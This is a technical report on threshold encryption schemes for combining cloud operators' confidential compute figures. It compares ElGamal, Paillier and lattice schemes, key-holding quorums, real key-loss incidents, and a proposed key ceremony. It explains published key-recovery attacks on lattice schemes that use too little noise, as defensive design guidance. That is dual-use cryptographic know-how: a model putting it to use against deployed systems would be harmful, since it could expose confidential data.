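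Everything more specific is inference or hearsay. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, examined the algorithms listed in the NSA's advisory for organizations to search for. They include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the old signature scheme DSA and "deprecated Diffie-Hellman groups", but not RSA. The advisory allows 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 where an organization can't yet use the new standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only alongside big progress in building quantum computers, and nobody has mentioned such progress.

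Steve Bellovin reaches a similar conclusion in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and adds that the continued acceptance of RSA suggests AI systems have made no progress on factoring large numbers. But Bellovin relies on Valsorda's analysis, so his agreement is not really independent evidence. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, later added that a reliable source had told him the most common 256-bit curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean that an attack exists but still requires a great deal of computation.

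There are reasons for caution. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one off its list doesn't imply that it is insecure. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, at first told people to assume that RSA was affected too. He then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

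Valsorda's reading still seems the most likely. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend 3,072-bit RSA for new root certificates, which may stay in use for many years, if it knew of a practical way to factor numbers of that size.

### Consequences for ElGamal and Paillier

ElGamal on a 256-bit curve is the version most at risk. It was attractive because its ciphertexts were only about 64 bytes. An attacker who computed the discrete logarithm of the joint public key could read every report encrypted under that key, so even an expensive attack might be worthwhile. Moving to P-384 would increase each ciphertext to about 96 bytes, which four operators could easily handle.

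ElectionGuard's version, modulo a 4,096-bit prime, is harder to judge. It depends on the same problem as Diffie–Hellman, and the NSA's list includes "deprecated" groups of that kind. Valsorda takes this to mean Diffie–Hellman modulo a prime in general, which people should already have stopped using. But the NSA's earlier list of approved algorithms included Diffie–Hellman with primes of 3,072 bits or more, so "deprecated" may refer only to primes shorter than ElectionGuard's.

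However, ElectionGuard's exponents are taken modulo a 256-bit number, q, as they are on the suspect curves. Baby-step giant-step would take about 2^128 steps to find such an exponent, and in 1997 Victor Shoup proved that no method that works in every group can do much better. An attack that makes 256-bit curves much weaker must therefore exploit something about the curves, and there is no reason to expect it to work modulo a prime. A cautious designer could still choose the prime modulus p so that (p − 1)/2 is also prime, and use exponents nearly as long as p. That would take about 16 times as much computation, which four operators could easily handle.

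RSA appears to have survived, which helps Paillier because both depend on factoring being hard. The DeepMind result is another reason to reject a 1,024-bit N, and the NSA's advice supports using 3,072 bits rather than the 2,048 that Friedman and colleagues used in their timings.

| Scheme | What an attacker must solve | Likely position in December 2026 | Choice for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElGamal on a 256-bit curve | Discrete logarithms on the curve | Probably weakened | Move to P-384 or another scheme |
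| ElGamal modulo a 4,096-bit prime | Discrete logarithms modulo p | No known new attack | Keep p, consider a longer q |
| Paillier | Factoring N | No known new attack at 2,048 bits or more | Use at least 3,072 bits |

A large enough quantum computer would break all three, and the class-group scheme as well.

### Reports that anyone can record

The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt years later. They normally have to intercept such data, but they could download the encrypted compute reports from the bulletin board, where each is labeled with the operator's name and the quarter.

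Refreshing or deleting the key shares would not help, because the joint public key stays the same and the attacker can compute the private key from it without the shares. Replacing the key each quarter would help a little with Paillier, because the attacker would have to factor a new N each time. With ElGamal modulo a prime p, most of the work in the best known attack depends only on p, so after breaking one key the attacker could break others that use the same p with much less computation.

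How much this matters depends on how long a compute figure stays sensitive. Some of the NSA's secrets have to stay secret for 75 years or more, as Bellovin notes on SMBlog, whereas most people's shopping history does not. A compute figure is somewhere in between, and five to ten years seems a reasonable guess. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, so a rival gains little from knowing how busy a company's data centers were a decade ago. But 40 consecutive quarterly figures would show how the company responds to demand and competition, and an old figure could embarrass a company that had told its government or investors something different.

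A report posted in early 2027 would then have to stay secret until sometime between 2032 and 2037. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange. If a new reporting system relied only on ElGamal or Paillier, operators would have to trust those schemes beyond that deadline.

One remedy is to keep the ciphertexts off the public board. Voting researchers have worked out how to do this while still allowing public checking, and call the result everlasting privacy. Each operator publishes only a commitment to its figure, which contains no information about the figure. For example, operator A could commit to 4 by publishing 2^4 × 3^2 modulo 23, which is 6. But 2^1 × 3^1 is also 6, so the commitment could just as well hide 1. It could in fact hide any figure from 0 to 10, so no computer,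 not even a quantum one, can tell which figure A committed to.

The operators send the encrypted figures and random numbers to the key-holders privately. The key-holders publish the total and the sum of the random numbers, and anyone can check these against the product of the commitments. A future codebreaker could forge an opening for an old commitment, but the total would already have been checked by then. To read a report, the codebreaker would need a copy of the private ciphertext, which an insider could leak.

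### Adding with lattices

The operators can sign their reports with ML-DSA, and the key-holders can use ML-KEM to encrypt the shares they send one another in the key ceremony. Without ML-KEM, someone who recorded the ceremony might later decrypt the shares. But neither standard supports adding encrypted numbers, so the operators need a different lattice scheme to encrypt the reports themselves.

A common choice is BFV, named after the cryptographers Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren. It hides a figure by adding small random errors, called noise, that the key-holders can round away. The following toy version works with whole numbers modulo 100,000 and multiplies every figure by 1,000, which leaves the last three digits free for noise. As in the Paillier example, operators A and B report 41 and 19.

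The key-holders first agree on a public random number, 31,415. Each picks a small secret and a small error, multiplies 31,415 by minus the secret, adds the error and publishes the result modulo 100,000. The regulator's secret is 3 and its error is 2, so its result is −94,243 and it publishes 5,757. The auditor, with secret −2 and error −1, publishes 62,829. The operator, with secret 4 and error 1, publishes 74,341. Modulo 100,000, these add up to the joint public key, 42,927. The matching private key is the sum of the secrets, 3 − 2 + 4 = 5, which nobody computes.

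Without the errors, anyone could find the secrets with school algebra. In the real scheme, each of these numbers is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients. Finding the secrets from the noisy results is a version of the learning-with-errors problem. Nobody knows a practical way to solve it at the sizes in use, even with a quantum computer.

To encrypt 41, A picks a small random multiplier, 6, and two errors, 3 and 1. It computes:

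- first half: 6 × 42,927 + 3 + 41,000, which leaves 98,565
- second half: 6 × 31,415 + 1, which leaves 88,491

B encrypts 19 with the multiplier 4 and errors −2 and 2, and gets 90,706 and 25,662. Adding the reports half by half gives 89,271 and 14,153.

For decryption, each key-holder multiplies the second half by its secret and adds fresh noise:

| | Regulator | Auditor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
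| Secret | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 14,153 times the secret | 42,459 | 71,694 | 56,612 |
| Added noise | 120 | −85 | 64 |
| Partial decryption | 42,579 | 71,609 | 56,676 |

Anyone can add the three partial decryptions to the first half, 89,271. The result is 60,135, which rounds to 60,000, so the total is 60.

A dishonest key-holder could add 5,000 to its partial decryption and turn the total into 65, so this scheme needs proofs too. These proofs are larger and more complex than Chaum–Pedersen proofs because each key-holder has to show that its secret and its noise are within set limits.

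This version also needs all three key-holders to decrypt. For a 2-of-3 rule, each can share its secret as points on a straight line, as ElectionGuard's guardians do. But the Lagrange weights can be very large here, and multiplying a partial decryption by its weight would also multiply the noise. Each key-holder can avoid this by applying its weight before adding the noise, so they must first agree on who is taking part.

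### Attacks on schemes with too little noise

Without the added noise, the regulator would publish 42,459, and anyone could divide that by 14,153 to get the regulator's secret, 3. At full size, a similar calculation would reveal a key share after a single decryption.

The noise also has to hide what remains after the partial decryptions are added together. If the key-holders decrypted A's report alone with no added noise, they would get 41,020. The last two digits come from A's random numbers, the key-holders' errors and the private key. They equal 6 times the sum of the errors, plus 3, plus the private key. Since A knows the 6 and the 3, it learns that 6 times the sum of the errors plus the private key is 17. One more report with different random numbers would give A a second equation, and A could solve the two for the private key, 5.

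In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio used this idea against CKKS, a lattice scheme for approximate arithmetic. Its decrypted results contain some of the noise, so an attacker could recover the private key just by encrypting known numbers and seeing the results. Their attack worked against several leading software libraries. BFV seemed safe because the owner of an unsplit key rounds the noise away before showing anyone the result. But with a split key, anyone who sees the partial decryptions also sees the noise.

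In 2024, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, and separately Cheon, Choe and colleagues, showed that rounding is not always enough even with an unsplit key. Both teams made the noise grow until decryption gave a wrong answer. Suppose a toy ciphertext encrypts 0 with a noise of 20. Adding 24 copies gives a noise of 480, which still rounds to 0, but adding 26 gives 520, which rounds to 1. The attacker then knows the noise was about 20, and can collect enough such values to solve for the key. Checri and colleagues' attack typically took less than an hour on a laptop and needed up to about a million decryptions. They also warned that threshold versions of BFV would be especially exposed if the key-holders left out the added noise.

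The fix, called noise flooding, is to make the added noise much larger than the noise it has to hide, for instance 2^40 times larger, and to choose a modulus big enough that the sum still rounds correctly. The toy key-holders' noise of around 100 is far too small to hide a remainder of 36. If key-holders decrypt only one verified total per quarter, an attacker will never get a million decryptions, but the key-holders still need the noise because one careless partial decryption is enough to expose a share.

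For four reports of up to 100,000 units each, a polynomial of 4,096 coefficients and a modulus of about 100 bits would leave ample room for the flooding. Each report would take about 100 kilobytes before any proofs, compared with 768 bytes for Paillier, but the same ciphertext could carry 4,096 separate figures.

### What the lattice papers mean for a compute total

The polynomials that make BFV fast also give its lattices extra structure. NIST's standards use a similar structure, and Anthropic's quantum attack exploits it.

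In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of outside cryptographers that includes Micciancio and Dan Boneh calls the amount of computation the attack needs "galactic". Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports the group's estimate of far more than 2^1000 operations, even against the weakest settings of the NIST standards. The best previous attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme.

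The attack matters more for the long term because it shows that making structured lattices larger adds much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether this will make the standards easier to break. The 2^1000 estimate also doesn't apply directly to BFV, which uses larger polynomials and a much larger modulus relative to its noise. Lattice schemes have also had less scrutiny than factoring. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, although no production system was affected.

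An operator whose reports must stay secret for ten years could reasonably prefer lattices without the extra structure. Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on these lattices, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind them. Schemes that use them are usually less efficient, but four operators with one figure each would hardly notice. With the same sizes as before, a report would contain 4,097 numbers and take up about 51 kilobytes, half as much as with BFV, because it holds only one figure. The public key includes a table of nearly 17 million random numbers, but every computer can regenerate the table from a short seed, as in the encryption scheme FrodoKEM.

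CIRG also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, which is fairly easy when the figures only need to be added. Each operator can split its figure into two random-looking pieces that add up to the figure modulo 2^20 (1,048,576). A might split its 41,200 into 700,000 and 389,776. It encrypts the first piece with ElGamal or Paillier and the second with a lattice scheme. The key-holders decrypt the sum of the first pieces and the sum of the second pieces, then add them modulo 2^20 to get the total. An attacker would have to break both schemes to read a report. The range proof is the difficult part, because it has to show that two pieces encrypted in different ways together make a permitted figure.

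### Software and standards

A few organizations already use software for threshold lattice encryption. The open-source libraries OpenFHE and Lattigo include threshold BFV. Tune Insight, the company behind the current version of MedCo, maintains Lattigo. The French company Zama splits the key of a related scheme, TFHE, among servers run by different organizations, so that blockchain applications can compute on encrypted balances.

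A developer would still have to add a lot to Lattigo or OpenFHE to total compute figures. Lattigo's protocols assume that key-holders follow the rules, so they don't include proofs of correct decryption. OpenFHE lets programmers choose between a fixed amount of noise and noise flooding, and a regulator would have to check that they chose flooding.

Official standards are further behind. An ISO standard has covered exponential ElGamal and Paillier since 2019, but it does not cover how to split their keys. NIST has been preparing a call for threshold schemes, with drafts in January 2023 and March 2025. One part of the call covers splitting the keys of algorithms that NIST has already standardized, such as its signature schemes. The other covers newer tools, including zero-knowledge proofs and fully homomorphic encryption, the family that includes BFV.

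NIST wants the submissions mainly as reference material for public analysis and has not promised to turn any of them into a standard. A regulator that wanted to sum compute figures with lattice-based encryption in 2027 would have to commission its own specification and pay outside cryptographers to try to break it.

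## Key-holding arrangements for a regulator, an auditor and operators compared

ElGamal, Paillier and the lattice schemes all allow many rules for who must cooperate to decrypt. For a compute total, the obvious key-holders are the regulator, the auditor and Operators A to D. In a t-of-n arrangement, any t key-holders can decrypt, and any n − t + 1 can prevent decryption by refusing. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, raising t makes reports harder to read but also makes the total easier to block.

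The table compares five arrangements. The second column lists who could open an individual report by colluding and skipping the checks on what they decrypt. The last column assumes that each key-holder independently has a 2% chance of losing its share over the life of the key. The 2% figure is invented and useful only for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who can read a report | Who can block the total | Lost shares it survives | Chance of losing the total |
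|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator and auditor | Those two together | Either one | None | 4.0% |
| 2-of-3: regulator, auditor, operators' representative | Any two | Any two | Any one | 0.12% |
| 6-of-6 | All six together | Any one | None | 11.4% |
| 4-of-6 | Any four | Any three | Any two | 0.015% |
| Nested: regulator, auditor and any three operators | The regulator, the auditor and three operators together | The regulator, the auditor or any two operators | One operator's | 4.2% |

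If too many key shares are lost, the operators can encrypt their figures again under a new key. This requires another key ceremony and new proofs, and it causes some delay, which a reluctant operator might not mind.

### Two key-holders or three

If only the regulator and the auditor hold key shares, no operator can delay a total, which is the main attraction for the regulator. This arrangement is also the simplest to run. But the auditor can block the total, and the regulator couldn't reshare the key without the auditor's help, even if the two were in a dispute. Operators have little reason to like this arrangement because their privacy depends entirely on the auditor refusing improper requests.

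A 2-of-3 rule that includes an operators' representative takes away the auditor's veto. If the auditor loses its share or withdraws, the regulator and the representative can still decrypt the total and reshare the key. This is probably the best of the five arrangements for a regulator that cares most about getting a figure every quarter.

The regulator and the auditor can still read every report without the representative, so the representative doesn't protect the operators from them as the operators might expect. The representative can now also read every report with either the regulator or the auditor. If the representative works for Operator A, Operator D has to worry that A and the auditor will read D's report without the regulator finding out. A law firm would be a safer choice than an employee of one operator. The operators gain some protection against a regulator that wants to suppress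 an awkward total, because the auditor and the representative can publish it.

### A share for every operator

Under a 6-of-6 rule, all six key holders must take part in decryption, so every operator has the same veto as a MedCo hospital that runs its own unit. This protects a report as well as any split key can, but it also lets any operator block the total. A regulator could accept that risk in a voluntary pilot, where the operators want to see the total and would lose it by refusing, but the rule would be a poor choice under a law that the operators resent.

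A 4-of-6 rule is the least likely to fail by accident. It has 15 smallest quorums:

- six with the regulator, the auditor and two operators
- eight with three operators and either the regulator or the auditor
- one with all four operators and nobody else

The quorum of four operators harms secrecy less than one might expect, because four operators willing to collude can tell one another their figures anyway. But the four can decrypt without the regulator or the auditor, who cannot stop them and might never hear about it.

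A quorum of the regulator, the auditor, A and B is more dangerous for the other operators. It could read C's and D's reports separately, whereas from the published total it could work out only the sum of those two figures. The operators are assured that nobody can decrypt without at least two of them. The regulator must therefore persuade two operators to cooperate every quarter, and any three operators can block the total.

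### Building the nested rule

The nested rule gives the regulator and the auditor a veto each, but no single operator has one. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, show how to build such rules from two kinds of split. If everyone in a group must take part, the secret is split into random numbers that add up to it, one for each member. If any k members are enough, the secret is split using Shamir's method. Each piece can itself be split in either way, to any depth.

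In the toy ElGamal system, the private key was 7, exponents were taken modulo 11, and the combined report (8, 9) encrypted a total of 6. The three original secrets were 3, 5 and 10, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. Under the nested rule, the regulator keeps the 3 and the auditor keeps the 5. The four operators share the 10 using the parabola 10 + 7x + 6x², which gives 1 to A, 4 to B, 8 to C and 2 to D.

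Suppose D is absent. The others raise 8, the first half of the combined report, to their shares:

| Key-holder | Share | Partial decryption, modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 3 | 6 |
| Auditor | 5 | 16 |
| Operator A | 1 | 8 |
| Operator B | 4 | 2 |
| Operator C | 8 | 4 |

The Lagrange weights for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 3, −3 and 1. The operators' part of the mask is therefore 8³ × 2^(−3) × 4 = 256, which is 3 modulo 23. Multiplying that by the regulator's 6 and the auditor's 16 gives 288, which is 12 modulo 23. This is the same mask as before, so dividing 9 by 12 again gives 18, or 2^6.

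Nobody has to know the whole key to set this up. The regulator and the auditor each pick a secret and publish the matching public key, 8 and 9, with a Schnorr proof. The operators run a 3-of-4 key ceremony, which produces the public key 12. The product of the three public keys is the joint public key, 13. With Paillier, combining the operators' shares introduces an extra factor in the exponent, as in Damgård and Jurik's scheme, and the regulator and the auditor would have to include the same factor in their exponents.

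The regulator can split its secret, 3, in the same way. With the line 3 + 6x modulo 11, three officials get the shares 9, 4 and 10, and any two of them can act for the regulator. The first two officials compute 8^9 and 8^4, which reduce to 9 and 2. Squaring the 9 and dividing by 2 gives 6, the partial decryption in the table. The auditor and the operators don't need to know how the regulator has divided its secret, and they don't need to be involved when the regulator reshares it after an official leaves.

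Ordinary Shamir sharing could also produce the nested rule, with eight shares of which any seven can decrypt. The regulator and the auditor would get two shares each, and each operator would get one. Decryption could then proceed without one operator, but not without the regulator or the auditor, because losing either would leave only six shares. This would work with software that supports only t-of-n rules, as long as one party can hold two shares.

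Extra shares can't produce every rule, though. Suppose the regulator and the auditor normally decrypt together, but in an emergency a court official and the operators' representative can decrypt instead. One member of each pair must hold at least half the shares needed for a quorum, so those two could decrypt together, which the rule forbids. Benaloh and Leichter use this argument to prove that no weighting works. The key can instead be split into two separate sums, one for each pair. In the toy system, the regulator and the auditor could hold 3 and 4, and the other pair 1 and 6.

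An older method by Ito, Saito and Nishizeki splits the key separately for every permitted quorum. The nested rule has four smallest quorums of five key-holders each, so the method would need 20 pieces instead of six.

### What each side gets from the nested rule

Under the nested rule, nobody can decrypt anything without the regulator. No single operator can block the total, but two acting together can. If decryption required only two of the four operators, blocking it would take three operators, but the regulator, the auditor, A and B could together read C's and D's reports.

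Requiring three operators avoids that problem. Nobody could read D's report without help from A, B and C, who can work out D's figure from a public total anyway. As long as the total is public, the operators therefore get almost as much secrecy as under 6-of-6, and three is the smallest number that achieves this. If the total goes only to the regulator, D has good reason to want a veto.

### How the chances of loss work out

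A 3-of-3 rule, like the one that left the IACR unable to decrypt its 2025 election results, requires all three key-holders to keep their shares. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing the total is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the total is lost only if at least two shares are lost, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%, about 50 times lower. Under a 6-of-6 rule, the chance of loss is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%.

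Under the nested rule, the chance that at least three operators keep their shares is 0.98⁴ + 4 × 0.02 × 0.98³, or 99.77%. The chance that the regulator and the auditor both keep theirs is 96.04%. Multiplying the two gives 95.8%, so the total has a 4.2% chance of being unreadable. Almost all of that risk comes from the regulator and the auditor, who can reduce it by splitting their own secrets. If each divides its secret among three staff members so that any two can recover it, and each person has the same 2% risk of losing their part, the chance that the total is unreadable falls to 0.47%.

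These figures assume that nobody replaces a missing share. Suppose the 2% is an annual risk, and the key-holders test every share each quarter and reshare whenever one is missing. A 2-of-3 key would then fail only if two shares were lost in the same quarter, and the annual risk would drop from 0.12% to about 0.03%. Testing can't protect a 6-of-6 key in this way because losing one share makes decryption impossible.

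The assumption that shares disappear independently matters more. If all the key-holders use the same kind of device, and a faulty update has a 1% chance of erasing every share, the risk for 2-of-3 rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. The risk for 4-of-6 rises from 0.015% to 1.0%, so having three more key-holders would make hardly any difference.

### The ballot box in Basel

To decrypt votes in the Swiss e-voting system, an administrative board and an electoral board must each enter a password, and a set of servers run by Swiss Post must take part. On 5 March 2026, the canton of Basel-Stadt reported that it might have lost access to the administrative board's password, and two days later it gave up trying to decrypt 2,048 votes. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that all the keys to the electronic ballot box failed.

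Officials from five other cantons reviewed their own procedures afterwards. The Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026) describes how each board stores its password on three PIN-protected USB sticks. If each stick had an independent 2% chance of failing, all three would fail eight times in a million. But the administrative board keeps its sticks in one safe, and each stick erases itself after ten wrong PINs. A fire could destroy all three, and someone who had written down the wrong PIN could erase all three by trying it repeatedly.

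As a precaution, the cantons that had been using such sticks decided to replace all three in each set. All the cantons now also keep a copy of the administrative board's password on an offline computer in case the sticks are faulty, but the same board looks after the computer, also in a safe. The cantons therefore checked whether anyone could open a safe alone, including with the emergency keys and master passwords for its two-person lock. They mainly concluded that the procedures work if people follow them.

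The loss may not have been an accident. Swissinfo reports that prosecutors found evidence that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and that Basel has suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year. A 2% figure for accidents does not cover deliberate loss. If two operators preferred that no total came out, they could claim to have lost their shares in the same week, and the nested rule would fail.

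### Opposed interests in the Danish sugar-beet auction

In Denmark, a sugar company, a farmers' association and a research project shared control of an auction in 2008. Several thousand farmers grew sugar beets under contract to Danisco, the country's only processor. After the EU cut its support for beet production, farmers needed to trade those contracts so production could move to the farms where it was most profitable. Each farmer would state how much they wanted to buy or sell at each possible price, and the auctioneer would find the price at which supply matched demand.

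*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, explains why neither Danisco nor the growers' association, DKS, could run the auction alone. The bids revealed a farmer's productivity and financial position, which Danisco could have used when renegotiating contracts. Danisco would not leave the auction to DKS because, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, the contracts could serve as security for farmers' debts to the company. Hiring a consulting firm would have been very expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on whether its security was good enough.

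The three key-holders were Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the research project that had developed the system. Each party's server held a different two of the three private keys. No server could read a bid alone, but any two together could. Each party's representative kept its keys on a password-protected USB stick. Two parties held each key, so if one party had lost its stick, the other two could have replaced it.

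The auction on 14 January 2008 had 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights were traded. In a survey, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important. Danisco and DKS were satisfied and had already used the system a second time when Bogetoft and colleagues wrote their account.

The arrangement resembles the 2-of-3 rule for compute, with Danisco and DKS as the opposing sides and the researchers in the auditor's place. The researchers had no stake in the price of beets, though they wanted their technology to succeed. All three parties assumed that nobody would actively cheat. None of them wanted the responsibility of storing the bids, so they had little reason to collude. A regulator might not want to store companies' secrets either, but it would have an obvious use for them.

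Operator A would like to see D's figure and hide its own, so the cloud companies are reasonably good guards against one another, and it is fair to count them as four separate parties when judging who can read a report. But all four might prefer not to report at all, so it is safer to treat them as a single party that could block the total.

### Testing whether the key-holders are separate

The auditor is the hardest key-holder to keep independent, because somebody has to choose and pay it. If the regulator can appoint and dismiss the auditor, the auditor may find it difficult to refuse a request. If the operators pay, it may find it difficult to offend them. The arrangements differ in how well they cope with either problem:

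| Arrangement | If the auditor obeys the regulator | If the auditor obeys the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator and auditor | The regulator can read every report | The operators can block the total |
| 2-of-3 | The regulator can read every report | The operators' side can read every report and block the total |
| 6-of-6 | The regulator still needs all four operators | Little changes, since any operator can already block the total |
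| 4-of-6 | The regulator needs only two operators | Three operators can read the fourth's report, and two can block the total |
| Nested | The regulator still needs three operators | The operators can block the total but can't read a report without the regulator |

A strong argument for the nested rule is that reports stay fairly safe even if the auditor is not independent. Under any of the rules, it would help to appoint the auditor for a fixed term, with both sides' agreement, and to pay the fee from a common fund.

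Key-holders who are formally independent may also depend on the same equipment. In the Danish auction, the three parties used identical Dell laptops running Windows XP, and software from the research project that held one of the shares. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes a more careful approach at Swiss Post, whose four servers run Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Windows, so one bug is unlikely to expose all four. Several teams run the servers, but all apparently under Swiss Post's authority, so an instruction from management could reach every server.

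Organizers may have a good motive for making key-holders less independent. Benaloh and colleagues point out that if a lost key prevents an election's count, people will probably blame the organizer rather than the volunteer who lost it. That gives the organizer a reason to keep copies of everyone's keys, even with no intention of reading any votes. A regulator that has promised its government a quarterly total would have a similar reason. The other key-holders should decline any offer to store backups of their keys.

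An audit firm may well keep its files with one of the large cloud companies that would be reporting compute. If the auditor's share were on Operator A's servers, an employee of A might be able to copy it. Under the 2-of-3 rule, A would then need only the representative's share to read its rivals' reports.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes protections that the big cloud companies offer. Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys, so the company can't read what it stores. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell confidential computing, which processes data inside isolated hardware that the cloud company's staff can't see into. These features help only if the auditor has turned them on and configured them correctly. It would be simpler to require every key-holder to keep its share, and all backups of it, on hardware that no other key-holder or operator controls.

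### Orders to surrender a share

A government could also try to get the shares by law. Suppose a regulator wants to read D's report and can obtain binding orders against the other key-holders. It already has its own share, so it would need one order if the auditor is the only other key-holder, and also one under 2-of-3. It would need three under 4-of-6, four under the nested rule, and five under 6-of-6, including one against D itself. As with PrivEx's servers, putting a key-holder such as the auditor in another country would add some protection.

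If a key-holder keeps its share in the cloud, an order to disclose the share could go to the cloud company instead. Lu notes that Amazon discloses customers' content when a law or binding order requires it, and that Microsoft responds to valid legal process. An auditor that had not encrypted its share with its own key could therefore lose control of it without a chance to object.

In the United States, the government might not need the shares. Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, probably doesn't protect customers' records of compute purchases and usage, because cloud companies already keep these for routine business. A law requiring companies to report plain facts, such as how much compute a training run used, would probably survive a free-speech challenge too. If so, Congress could require Operator D to report its figure in readable form.

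A split key can't protect D from such a law, but D would know about the demand and could contest it in court. A quorum of other key-holders, by contrast, could read D's report without D finding out, and a court might order them to keep it secret.

Lu also argues that forcing a cloud company to write new decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of speech. This argument would be of little help to a key-holder whose software can already decrypt any ciphertext, since obeying the order would require no new code. It would help more if the key-holder's device could decrypt only the product of a full set of reports, because someone would have to rewrite the software before it could decrypt anything else. This is untested, and it would not prevent a court from ordering the key-holder to hand over the key share if the device allows anyone to extract it.

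Benaloh and colleagues propose putting the shares in secure hardware that signs a record of every decryption and, at the end, a record that it has deleted its share. The hardware decrypts whatever the election administrator submits, and the administrator has to publish the signed records afterwards. In a compute system that worked this way, the operators would eventually see if the key-holders had decrypted something other than the total, or if a record was missing, but too late to keep the figure secret. They would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturers.

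## A key ceremony and rotation schedule for compute totals

Under the nested rule, decryption requires the regulator, the auditor and any three of the four operators. The plan below is a design for managing such a key, with a total every month instead of every quarter. Nobody has built or tested it, though many of its steps come from ceremonies that other organizations already hold.

### Decisions before anyone generates a key

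The six key-holders should agree on the rules in writing beforehand, because a ceremony is a bad time to argue about them.

| Decision | Choice in this design |
|---|---|
| Scheme and key size | Exponential ElGamal modulo a 4,096-bit prime p, with (p − 1)/2 also prime and exponents almost as long as p |
| Reporting unit | Whole units of 10^21 FLOP per calendar month, from 0 to 131,071, with a fixed peak speed, number format and utilization for each chip model |
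| Quorum | The regulator, the auditor and any three operators |
| Shares inside the regulator and the auditor | Three staff each, any two of whom can act |
| What the key may open | One total a month, made from exactly one report per operator |
| Late or mistaken reports | The key-holders wait for a late report, and operators carry corrections into the next month |
| Who sees the encrypted reports | The six key-holders only, while the public sees a hash of each report |

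The long exponents are a precaution after the warnings of December 2026. The toy ElGamal modulus, 23, already has this form because (23 − 1)/2 = 11 is prime.

Keeping the encrypted reports off the public board protects them from outsiders who would record them now and break ElGamal later. Posting a hash of each report instead is enough to show that nobody has swapped it, and nobody can decrypt a hash. The public can no longer repeat the addition, but each of the six key-holders can, and they have reasons to expose one another's mistakes or cheating.

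The rules must also cover absences. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has five holders of its root key and needs three of them to sign. Under its manual, holders are expected at two or three scheduled signings a year and at any unexpected ones. Before a long trip, they must either pack their signing hardware or warn the others. Compute key-holders would be needed more often, to produce monthly totals, so each should have a legal duty to take part and a named deputy.

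An operator might boycott the ceremony to delay reporting. If Operator D stays away, A, B and C can set up a 2-of-3 split, and D still has to report. The regulator and auditor could then read D's reports with the help of two of D's rivals, instead of the three they would have needed if D had attended.

### The day of the ceremony

IANA's *Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people to generate a root key. It requires 20 to set up the first hardware module, when seven volunteers receive recovery shares. The compute ceremony is closer in size to the second event, with 18 people: three staff each from the regulator and the auditor, a key-holder and a deputy from each operator, an administrator, two witnesses and a technician. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says a typical root ceremony takes three to four hours and the first took about eight,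 so the first compute ceremony should have a full day.

1. The administrator checks everyone's identity documents against a list agreed in advance. Each organization has published a hash of its public signing key on its own website, and the other five compare it with the key in front of them.
2. Each of the ten share-holders unpacks a new laptop that their own organization bought. Someone from another organization compares its serial number and the number on its tamper-evident bag with figures the manufacturer sent separately. The share-holders then install software whose hash the auditors have published.
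3. The regulator's three officials create a 2-of-3 key, the auditor's three staff create another, and the four operators create a 3-of-4 key. The product of the three public keys is the joint public key. As in Fedimint, everyone broadcasts a hash of their commitments before revealing them.
4. The share-holders check their shares and everyone's proofs, then read out a hash of the complete record from their own screens.
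5. The operators encrypt dummy figures, and the key-holders open the trial total.
6. They repeat the trial with one operator out of the room.
7. Each share-holder seals a spare copy of their share in a numbered bag, to be kept at a second site that their organization controls.
8. The administrator publishes the transcript.

On step 1, a participant in a discussion among ElectionGuard's developers argued that public checking of guardians' keys can continue after the ceremony, but conceded that a change to a published key may mean undoing the ceremony and repeating it. Finishing the check is easier while the 18 people are still in one room.

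The cross-checks in step 4 follow *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of NIST's SP 800-57 guidance. Before anyone uses a public key, the draft requires assurance that the key is valid and that its owner has the private key. Schnorr proofs show that the owner has the private key. To test validity, each device raises every published value to the power (p − 1)/2 and checks that the result is 1. In the toy system, 13^11 leaves a remainder of 1 but 5^11 leaves 22, so the devices would reject 5.

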